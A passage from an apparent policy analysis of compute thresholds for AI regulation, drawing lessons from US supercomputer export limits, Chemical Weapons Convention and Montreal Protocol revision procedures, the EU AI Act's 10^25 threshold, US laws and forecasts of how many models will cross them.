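Clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software, technicians had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Clusters were also unsuited to problems that do not divide into parts that many machines can work on at once. Industry experts estimated the market for the computers that still handled such problems at about 300 a year, close to the number considered trackable in the 1995 study.

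Departments disagreed about how much these drawbacks mattered. Within the Defense Department, two science and technology offices thought clusters made every limit on fast computers ineffective, while the Defense Intelligence Agency thought countries of concern still faced significant obstacles. The State Department told GAO in 2002 that fast computers could no longer be controlled. It added that clusters could do the vast majority of the same work, and that American nuclear weapons laboratories were replacing their central machines with networks.

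GAO was in a somewhat awkward position because it had called the limit ineffective in 2000 and then criticised the next two increases as premature. Commerce cited the earlier finding in response. GAO answered that a country building its own cluster lost time, speed and reliability, and that a higher limit let it avoid those losses by buying a finished machine. This is a fair defence of a limit that countries could get around, though the benefit was small. Westin noted that the 85,000 limit took effect almost a year before the Defense Department expected other countries to build clusters that fast, so waiting would have gained about a year.

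The comparison suggests that an AI rule should count all the computing power an owner uses for one training run, wherever the chips are, because developers could avoid a limit on each machine or building by spreading the run out. A cap on total training compute does this in principle, but inspectors would still have to find the smaller, unmonitored clusters.

### Replacing MTOPS

By 2000 experts in government and industry agreed that MTOPS was obsolete. But the 1997 law had written the measure into the notification rule, so officials needed Congress to change the unit, though they could raise the number on their own. The United States and 32 other countries coordinated exports of fast computers through a voluntary group called the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose common limit was 28,000 MTOPS. In December 2001 the European Union proposed removing the MTOPS limit, and most members favoured ending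 controls on computer hardware. The United States objected, partly because its own law required it to use MTOPS. It then raised its effective limit to 190,000 without the others' agreement, and some of them complained.

GAO collected twelve ideas for repairing or replacing the system. Counting processors instead of measuring speed would have kept the rule workable as chips got faster, but engineers could not agree on what counted as one processor. Rating each machine at the highest speed its owner could later upgrade it to would have closed one loophole but would not have covered clusters. Controls on the equipment that links computers would have covered clusters, but factories all over the world already made that equipment cheaply.

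Several experts wanted a limit that adjusted automatically. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed limits on supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them. One version would have required a licence only for computers fast enough to enter the Top 500, a public list of the world's most powerful machines that researchers update twice a year. The government could have set the limit at the 500th place, the 100th or any other. Supporters said this would avoid sudden jumps when one or two new chips came out. Under another version, from Sandia National Laboratory, officials would have checked every six months which American chips had entered mass production and set the limit at a multiple of their speed.

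Tying the export limit to a sales-based index or a place on the Top 500 list was an early form of frontier-relative threshold. It would have kept the limit close to the market without a new political decision each time. A government official objected that an index based on sales has no connection to national security, and the same is true of a Top 500 ranking. If ordinary computers became fast enough to design a submarine, the index would automatically free them for export.

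In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts high-precision floating-point operations per second and gives vector processors, the kind in many traditional supercomputers, three times the weight of ordinary ones. This weighting aims the limit at specialised machines, which few companies make, rather than the common chips that people put in clusters. The new measure resembles one that the State Department had dismissed in 2002, when it said that "adjusted Gflops" had the same problems as MTOPS and would favour some manufacturers over others. Like MTOPS, it rates theoretical speed rather than performance on real tasks. In June 2006 GAO reported that the President's February justification had again failed to meet all three legal requirements.

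### Why an AI ceiling would have to move the other way

The US government raised its export limit because fast computers had become widely available, whereas a ceiling on AI training compute would have to come down as methods improve. The American experience is therefore a better guide to thresholds that trigger extra rules, such as the EU's, than to a ceiling.

Raising a limit is politically easier than lowering one. According to officials, an August 2001 letter from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, a group formed by American computer companies, prompted the rise to 190,000 MTOPS. Companies gain sales when an export limit goes up. Lowering an AI ceiling would force companies to give up training runs that were legal the year before, so the industry that supplies much of the technical evidence would have a reason to argue against each revision.

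Delay would also have the opposite effect in an AI agreement. When the President had to wait 180 days or write a justification, the old export level stayed in place, which slowed some sales but was cautious about security. In an AI agreement, the same requirements would leave a ceiling that was too high in place for longer. A cautious procedure would lower the ceiling on schedule unless the parties agreed to stop it.

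Goodman and colleagues' test is harder to pass for AI. Under the export limit, the gap closed mainly because the lower bound rose, as ordinary computers caught up with the ones that weapons designers used. With AI, better chips raise the lower bound while better methods also reduce the upper one.

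## Treaty numbers that can change without a new treaty

American presidents could raise the export limit on their own authority, but changing a number in a treaty usually takes an amendment, which governments must negotiate and then ratify. Some treaties avoid this by putting technical details in a separate part of the text that the parties can change more quickly. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention used such a procedure to add nerve agents to a list, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol used another to speed up the phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Revisions still take time even when nobody has to ratify them.

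### The chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries it out. An annex lists chemicals in three schedules. The drafters based these on toxicity, history of use in warfare and commercial value, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Schedule 1 contains the most toxic warfare agents and their key ingredients. Countries must declare facilities that handle scheduled chemicals and let inspectors visit them.

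The ban is wider than the schedules, which mainly determine where inspectors look. Under a rule called the general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds only types and quantities that fit that purpose. A new nerve agent is therefore illegal as a weapon from the day someone invents it.

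*Article XV Amendments* sets out two ways to change the Convention. To amend the main text, a majority of all parties must vote in favour with none against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change. To change the schedules, a state sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend adoption or rejection. If any party objects to the recommendation within another 90 days, the matter goes to the next conference of all the parties, which can decide by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. Otherwise, the recommendation stands. An approved change binds all parties 180 days after the Director-General announces it. Without an objection, the process takes up to about a year.

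### From Salisbury to Schedule 1

The parties first changed the schedules because of Novichok agents, nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. On 4 March 2018 someone used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. The dates below come from *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), except those for the last two steps, which come from an OPCW notice (2019).

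| Date | Step | Months since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals | 7 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends adoption | 10 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 13 |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference of the parties approves the change | 21 |
| 7 June 2020 | The change takes effect | 27 |

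No state made a formal proposal in the first seven months. Guatemala had raised the possibility within a month of the attack, and Russia itself asked the OPCW's staff to draft a change, but only a member state can start the procedure. Russia's later objection delayed the change by about eight months. Without the objection, the change would have taken effect around October 2019.

Russia, the country accused of the attack, also gained a say in the response by objecting. It had made a rival proposal in five parts, which the Council rejected largely because one part, a group of 14 compounds, did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia dropped that part, and in November the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. Russia's additions included carbamates, which are chemically unrelated to Novichoks. According to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*, the United States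 researched carbamates during the Cold War but never made weapons from them.

The 27-month count is also generous, because it starts with the attack. The OPCW's scientific advisers had discussed Novichoks in 2011 but could not verify the published claims about them. Counted from 2011, the lag was about nine years.

The change put little burden on industry. *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, from Australia's safeguards office (ASNO), reports that no one in Australia had any past or current interest in making or using the newly listed chemicals. Lowering a compute ceiling would be harder on industry.

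### A ban that does not depend on a list

The slow revision did limited harm because the general purpose criterion already made Novichok weapons illegal. Only the duties to declare these chemicals and open the relevant facilities to inspection came late. A compute ceiling without a broader ban would lack this protection, so every training run below an outdated ceiling would be legal.

The drafters described families of molecules instead of naming each one, so that the new entries would last. Kelle estimates that the two families in the joint proposal cover about 3 × 10^11 possible structures, not counting those with rings in their side chains. Critics complained that some of these might be only mildly toxic.

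The next attack came within three months of the change. In August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an agent that combined features of two of the new entries but was still not on the list. Using it was illegal anyway. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete and recommends that the parties reaffirm the general purpose criterion.

Enforcing that criterion is harder than writing it. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other countries formally questioned Russia about the Navalny poisoning. Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not address their questions. When Kelle wrote, those countries had not requested a challenge inspection, the Convention's strongest tool.

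The criterion also fits AI imperfectly because it depends on intention. Someone making a nerve agent for an attack has a forbidden purpose, but a developer training a general model usually wants to sell a lawful product, even though the model may be able to help someone build a weapon. An AI version would have to ban dangerous capabilities as well as dangerous purposes. The rule about quantities might transfer more easily. A laboratory with tons of nerve agent can't plausibly claim to need it for medical research, and a company that says it is training a small translation model should not need 10^26 operations.

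### Adjusting the ozone limits

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The parties can adjust the amount or timing of cuts to substances the Protocol already covers, and an adjustment binds every party without ratification. Adding a substance requires an amendment, which governments have to ratify.

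The consolidated text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires the parties to base adjustments on scientific and technical assessments and circulate proposals six months before the meeting that considers them. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The change normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

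The parties soon used this power to tighten the limits.

| Substance | Strictest limit in 1987 | After the 1990 London meeting | After the 1992 Copenhagen meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Half the 1986 level | Zero from 2000 | Zero from 1996 |
| Halons | The 1986 level | Zero from 2000 | Zero from 1994 |

Developing countries had more time to comply, and the parties could allow exceptions for essential uses. In London the parties also agreed to meet again in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule" (*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990, reproduced by the Marine Mammal Commission).

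In London, the parties adopted adjustments and an amendment on the same day, 29 June 1990, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two procedures. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later. The amendment took effect on 10 August 1992, after more than 25 months, according to the treaty record for *Amendment To The Montreal Protocol On Substances That Deplete The Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment may have taken longer partly because it covered new substances and set up a fund for developing countries. But eight months seems typical of adjustments. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) announced that changes adopted on 7 December 1995 would take effect on 5 August 1996. Both times, about two of the eight months passed before the six-month waiting period began.

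The Protocol also has a rough counterpart to effective compute. It weights each chemical's tonnage by its ozone-depleting potential, an estimate of how much damage a given mass does, and the parties can revise these weights by adjustment. An AI treaty could likewise weight training compute by the efficiency of the methods used, so that a new discovery would change the weight but not the ceiling. The AI weights would be much harder to agree on, because a CFC molecule behaves the same in every country, while AI companies use different methods and keep them secret.

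Adjustments cannot limit anything outside the treaty's list. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not destroy ozone but warm the climate. The parties needed another amendment to limit those, and did not adopt it until 2016. If an AI treaty counted only training compute and developers shifted their effort to inference, the parties would also need an amendment, which is slower than an adjustment.

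### Agreements with an end date

States can also keep a treaty current by setting it to expire after a fixed term. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that governments use fixed terms as insurance. A government that cannot predict how a limit will affect it in ten years may refuse to accept the limit permanently, but agree to it for five years and renegotiate once it knows more.

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) uses a formal model to predict when states will limit an agreement to a fixed term. The model predicts that they will do so more often when the future is less certain and when they are more averse to risk, and less often when fixed terms are burdensome. These predictions held up well in a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security. Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* reports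 that the typical agreement in her sample has a fixed term, as do over 80 percent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. This is hard to reconcile with the common view that states make their promises credible by limiting their own future choices.

Her evidence explains why states choose fixed terms, but not whether those terms make the limits work better. Fixed terms may speed up negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as fixed-term and other short-term agreements. The term may not be the whole cause, since states may reserve permanent agreements for harder problems. But a quicker first agreement would be valuable for AI, because the limit also goes out of date during negotiations.

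The term would have to be very short. If the parties could tolerate a ceiling twice as high as they intended, they would need to renew it after ln 2 / ln g years, or about seven and a half months at g = 3 and three months at g = 16. The naval powers planned their review after eight years, and the American and Soviet governments took seven years to replace a missile agreement meant to last five. If an AI ceiling expired during talks that long, there would be no limit, which would strengthen the bargaining position of whichever party least wanted one.

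### The same delays in an AI treaty

The next table shows how much too high a compute ceiling would be by the end of each of these delays, calculated as g^L.

| Revision | Delay | At g = 3 | At g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustments of 1990, from adoption | 8 months | 2 times | 7 times |
| Novichok change, from formal proposal | 20 months | 6 times | 95 times |
| Ozone amendment of 1990, from adoption | 25 months | 10 times | 350 times |
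| Novichok change, from the attack | 27 months | 12 times | 530 times |

Even at the slow rate, a developer could achieve with 10^25 operations at the end of the Novichok delay what had taken 1.2 × 10^26 at the start. The ozone adjustments look much better only because the count starts when the parties voted. Including the required six months' notice of a proposal brings the delay to about 14 months and, at g = 3, raises the error to a factor of 3.6.

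An AI treaty could change its limits faster. The chemical weapons change waited for a yearly conference, then six months while governments prepared. Far fewer companies train frontier models than handle chemicals, so those companies would need less notice. If a permanent council could propose, approve and enforce a lower ceiling within three months, the ceiling would be 1.3 times too high at g = 3 and twice too high at g = 16. Nothing in either treaty's history suggests that rival powers would agree that quickly, though a council could avoid waiting for the next annual meeting.

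Ozone was an easier problem because scientists had an agreed measure of the damage each chemical did, and companies could sell substitutes, so ending CFCs did not mean ending refrigeration. No known substitute for a more capable AI model gives its owner the same advantages without the same risks. The ozone limits also had an obvious end point of zero production, which no improvement in manufacturing could make too lax. An AI ceiling above zero would have to keep falling to stay equally strict.

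The parties to the Montreal Protocol scheduled cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals years ahead, so the limits tightened on fixed dates without another vote. They needed a new decision only to change the pace. An AI ceiling on such a schedule would keep falling even if the parties deadlocked.

### What states give up

A government that accepts such a procedure gives up its right to refuse a particular change. An outvoted party to the Montreal Protocol has to obey the adjustment or leave. National legislatures also lose some control, because they approve the procedure once and do not vote on each new number. The European Commission can similarly amend the AI Act's compute threshold, but EU members have already given shared institutions far more authority than rival military powers would.

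The voting rule determines who can block a change. The Protocol first required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, so the heaviest users could together block a cut. The London Amendment replaced this requirement with the separate majorities of developing and other countries, according to the text published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Because this change was part of an amendment, the new rule did not take effect for two years.

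For AI, votes weighted by computing power would let the few countries with most of the chips block any reduction. One vote per country would let states with no frontier developers impose limits on states that have them, and the states with developers would probably not join. Separate majorities would not solve this if only two countries counted as leaders, because both would have to agree and either could block a change.

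Leading states would also want to be able to withdraw easily. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to become more powerful gives up more by accepting terms that make withdrawal difficult. If the United States and China each expected to gain from further AI progress, both would have reason to insist on a short notice period for withdrawal. Either could then avoid a lower ceiling by withdrawing, as the United States did from the ABM Treaty.

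## Compute thresholds in European and American law

The European Union's AI Act has a shortcut like the one in the ozone treaty. The European Commission, which carries out EU law, can change the Act's compute threshold without new legislation. France asked for an update in January 2025, but the threshold still appears to be the 10^25 operations that negotiators chose in 2023. In the United States, a veto or a change of president eliminated several thresholds before anyone had to revise them.

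### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks large enough to affect public health, safety or society across the EU. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it.

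The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, that developers usually know this one to three weeks before the main training run begins. The Commission can therefore find out about a model before it exists, which would be impossible with a capability test.

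The count includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A developer can calculate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, or from the size of the model and the amount of data. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree but can differ by up to a factor of two. That difference matters for a model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scores about as well as GPT-5. Epoch AI puts its count at 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, and nobody outside the company can say with confidence whether the model exceeds it.

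The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size and training data, its benchmark results, and how many people and businesses use it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that, exceptionally, it does not pose systemic risk.

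Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule made under a power granted by an existing law. The European Parliament or the member governments can block a delegated act within three months, or six if they ask for more time. A new threshold could therefore take effect about three months after the Commission adopts it, compared with eight months for an ozone adjustment.

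The phrase "state of the art" could justify either raising or lowering the threshold. One aim might be to keep covering models as capable as those that 10^25 operations could produce in December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the EU AI Act. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the threshold should then have dropped to about 5 × 10^23 by August 2026. If the aim is instead to stay equally far below the largest training runs, which have grown four- to fivefold a year, it should have risen to between 4 and 7 × 10^26, roughly a thousand times the threshold under the first aim.

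The Act's text gives grounds for both raising and lowering the threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which suggests a threshold that rises with the frontier. But the first reason it gives for amending the threshold is algorithmic improvement, which would normally lower it. Erben and colleagues leave the Commission to choose between getting early warning of what the largest new models can do and covering every model at a certain level of capability.

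### Calls for a higher number

Governments and companies have mostly asked the Commission to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that France wanted a new threshold in place by August 2025, when the duties began to apply. By July, Germany was also pressing for an increase, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Both countries wanted to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

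Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26. They thought the existing threshold would soon cover many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the Commission's staff could examine only a limited number properly. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, which left the threshold unchanged. Euronews (2025) quoted CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complaining that the package was a missed chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold".

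LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note from February 2026 that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, and Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) mentions a delegated act tentatively scheduled for 2026. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change. The Omnibus became law in July. It postponed the rules for many high-risk uses of AI but left the duties for the largest models on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, which mentions no new threshold.

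Almost two years after France's request, the threshold seems to be unchanged, although the Commission can set a new one without ratification and outside experts have supplied a figure. A quick procedure does not help until someone starts it, as with the Novichok agents, when seven months passed before any state made a formal proposal.

The delay has probably done little harm to safety, because a trigger that is too low covers too many models. It mainly creates extra paperwork for developers and extra work for the regulator. The Commission also seems to be choosing its own priorities. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. She added that models have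 become so advanced that they are increasingly hard to assess.

The February note also lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. This less visible delay may matter more, because the Commission would rely on those criteria to designate a capable model that used little compute.

### American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, created the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Companies planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government, explain how they would protect the model's parameters, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A specialised model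 can be dangerous in one field with far less compute than a general one needs.

These numbers were provisional, and the order required the Commerce Department to set its own and update them regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished setting its own numbers.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that also relied on a compute threshold. It specified when a modified model counts as a new one, which other rules left vague. Fine-tuning a covered model using more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, while a smaller change would have produced only a "derivative" of the original. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought it ignored smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous.

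The Biden administration tried a different approach in its last days with the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules. Besides restricting chips, the Framework required licences to export the parameters of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone could already download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since foreign buyers could download something better. The controls would therefore have loosened as open models improved, without a new government decision.

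The old export limits on computers followed the same reasoning about availability, but presidents had to revise them by hand, whereas the Framework's limit would have adjusted automatically. Epoch AI found that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on benchmarks, so by that measure a typical frontier model would have stayed under control for only about four months. A single open release anywhere would have freed every weaker model for export, which would have given great influence to whichever developer published the strongest open model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Framework, just before most of its requirements were due to apply.

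California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must meet its strictest requirements, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's definitions.

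The revenue test exempts universities and small companies from the full requirements, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A company with rich investors and no customers could train a very capable model and escape the heaviest duties. A treaty between rival powers could not use such a test, since a military laboratory has no revenue.

California's compute threshold may already have been too high when the state adopted it. GPT-5 came out the month before Newsom signed the law, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that it took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train. If that is right, the best-known new model of the year was not a "frontier model" under the law. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below its threshold, but the California law gives no official that power.

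California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, beginning with a report due by January 2027. It can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. A recommendation that lawmakers accepted in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, so even a smooth revision would take about a year. If efficiency tripled each year, developers would by then need only a third of the compute to reach the capability that prompted the change.

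### Forecasts of how many models will cross

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models would exceed the European and American thresholds by the end of 2028. They first projected the total computing power that developers would use for AI. Past data suggested that training compute grew 6.3-fold a year, while another forecast put growth in all AI computing at 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times as much weight and arrived at about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40 percent of this compute would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent for release in 2027 and 2028, with the rest used for experiments and running models.

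They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using data on 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023. The pattern was fairly steady in those years, with models ten times as large receiving between 8 and 13 times as much compute in total. Since each larger model also took ten times as much compute to train, there were about as many models between, say, 10^24 and 10^25 operations as between 10^23 and 10^24.

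| Models counted | April 2025 | Median forecast | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations | about 30 | 165 by end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 by end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | – | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 a year |

The last row is stable because models are spread evenly. As the largest training runs grow, the range above a fixed threshold widens and more models fall within it. But the range within a factor of ten of the record moves up with the record, so the number of models in it hardly changes.

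The forecast also suggests that raising a fixed threshold helps only temporarily. Raising the European threshold to 10^26 would cut the median forecast of models covered at the end of 2028 by about half. But if training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, they will be ten times larger in about a year and a half, and the regulator would face the same problem again. In the median forecast, the number of models above 10^26 grows about 2.7-fold a year from a low base.

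Kumar and Manning point out that their data leave out models that few people cite or use, so the true counts are probably higher. But some of the models they count will never be sold in Europe, and some generate only images or video, which the AI Act may not cover. The law could also count modified versions of a model separately, which they did not try to predict.

The forecast is hard to assess. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024. Four months later, Kumar and Manning counted about 30, though they may have used different methods. In April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months, which fits the forecast but is too vague to test it. Erben and colleagues produced a range of 25 to 2,007 models for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, which is far too wide to help a regulator decide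 how many people to hire.

GPT-5 gives one reason to expect fewer models to cross any fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that OpenAI matched Grok 4 with roughly an eighth of the training compute. If so, other companies may also use more of their chips for experiments and inference and fewer for enormous training runs. The lower count of models above the threshold would then look reassuring even though models were still improving.

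### Thresholds that move by rule

The last row of Kumar and Manning's table describes a frontier-relative threshold, which a regulator sets at some distance from the largest training run and which rises when a larger run sets a new record. An efficiency-adjusted threshold instead falls as methods improve, following the erosion formula given earlier, so that it keeps covering the same capability.

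The next table applies both to the EU threshold. In December 2023 the largest training run was for Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 operations, so the EU threshold was one fifth of the record. The table assumes that each year the record grows fourfold and efficiency improves threefold. The last column restates the frontier-relative threshold in effective compute, with 2023 as the reference date.

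| Years after 2023 agreement | Fixed | One fifth of the largest run | Efficiency-adjusted | Frontier-relative threshold in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^28 |

The frontier-relative rule produces sensible thresholds when used as a trigger. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. One fifth of that is 10^26, the threshold Erben and colleagues recommended the same year. They think a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and Kumar and Manning expect about that many models to fall within a factor of ten of the record each year.

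Still, Erben and colleagues hesitate to make the link automatic. A training run takes two to six months, and a developer who starts one below the threshold would want to know that it will still be below the threshold when it ends. A rising threshold can only help that developer, but a regulator that discovers it has overestimated the record would have to lower the threshold. Leading laboratories could also raise the threshold for everyone else by announcing an enormous run, or hold it down by keeping their largest run secret. Most seriously, the rule takes no account of efficiency, so a very capable model trained with little compute would fall further below the threshold every year.

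An efficiency-adjusted threshold would cover that model and many others. By the third year in the table, it would include older models that nobody now considers dangerous, unless the rule applied only to models trained after a certain date. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort and deal with the spread of capabilities by other means. Heim and Koessler agree that effective compute is a better guide to risk than a plain count of operations, but they consider it much harder to measure. Some companies have used it in their safety policies, but each needs to compare a new model only with its own earlier ones, while a regulator would have to compare models from different companies.

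To find the right rate of adjustment, researchers would have to train models with and without a new method, and outsiders cannot afford to do this at the scale of frontier models. Erben and colleagues suggest that the authorities pay for a limited number of these experiments. Meanwhile, they favour a permanent body that follows the field continuously, reviews the threshold twice a year and publishes the range in which it expects the next thresholds to fall. If training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, each new threshold would have to allow for a little more than a doubling before the next review.

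### Why a rising threshold makes a poor ceiling

A trigger that rises with the frontier leaves the regulator with a manageable number of models to examine. The obvious objection to using it as a ceiling is that it would restrain nothing, because it would rise along with the compute it was meant to limit. In the table, a ceiling that followed the trend would permit about 1,700 times as much effective compute after three years as at the start. A fixed ceiling would permit 27 times as much, and an efficiency-adjusted ceiling would permit no increase.

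The objection holds for a ceiling tied to a projected trend, or to training runs in countries outside the agreement. But a ceiling tied to the parties' own largest run behaves differently if they obey it. Suppose they agree that nobody may train a model with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run ever completed. Nobody can then break the record, so the ceiling stays at its original level. If the rule instead referred to the largest run of the previous year, the ceiling would fall by a factor of ten each year until ordinary research became illegal. If it allowed runs up to twice the record, each new record would raise the ceiling, and ten runs at the limit would raise it about a thousandfold.

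Even the version that freezes erodes like any fixed ceiling, and it could reward cheating. If someone secretly broke the record and the new run counted once the others discovered it, the violation would raise everyone's ceiling, much as Japan's battleships raised the naval limit in 1938. To prevent this, an agreement would need to freeze the record at a named model and date, which would have little advantage over simply stating a number.

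The Diffusion Framework's exemption would fail as a ceiling for a similar reason. If everyone could train models up to the level of the best open-weight model, a developer who wanted a higher limit could get one by publishing the weights of a stronger model, or by persuading a company outside the agreement to do so. The rule would therefore encourage open-weight releases, which no later agreement can reverse.

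### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

All these designs depend on training compute being a useful indicator of danger. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that it is a rather poor one, because small recent models often outperform older ones trained with much more compute, and the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing. She added that governments had given no convincing reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. She would prefer thresholds that change with the field, combined with other measures of risk.

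Compute predicts a model's average performance over many tasks much better than its performance on any one of them, and a single ability may be enough to make a model dangerous. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Versions trained with less than about 2 × 10^22 operations could hardly add or multiply, but performance jumped above that level. Some researchers think such jumps come from tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Even if they are right, a regulator cares whether instructions for a weapon work, and instructions that nearly work are much less dangerous.

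CERRE, a Brussels research centre, objects to the European threshold on legal grounds (2025). The AI Act was originally technology-neutral, regulating AI by how people use it. Lawmakers added the compute threshold after ChatGPT appeared, and CERRE sees relying on one quantity as a departure from that neutrality. A rule that names a particular input can go out of date when developers change how they work.

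Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that regulatory duties should apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, rather than to individual models. The duties would not depend on how a company divided its compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference. They would also cover dangerous internal work that never becomes a released model. California's law moves slightly in this direction by considering revenue as well as compute.

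In reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler argue that compute only has to serve as a first filter, followed by tests of the model itself. The filter should show regulators where large risks might arise and make companies invest in understanding those risks. Most AI rules, in their view, should not depend on compute at all. Measures that track danger more closely, such as test results or the number of users, are available too late to serve as the filter.

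This answers the complaint that a threshold covers harmless models, since the developer can show that they are harmless. It helps less with dangerous models that used little compute, because the later tests apply only to models above the threshold. Under the European law, the Commission can designate such a model, although it would first have to notice it, while California and New York rely on the threshold.

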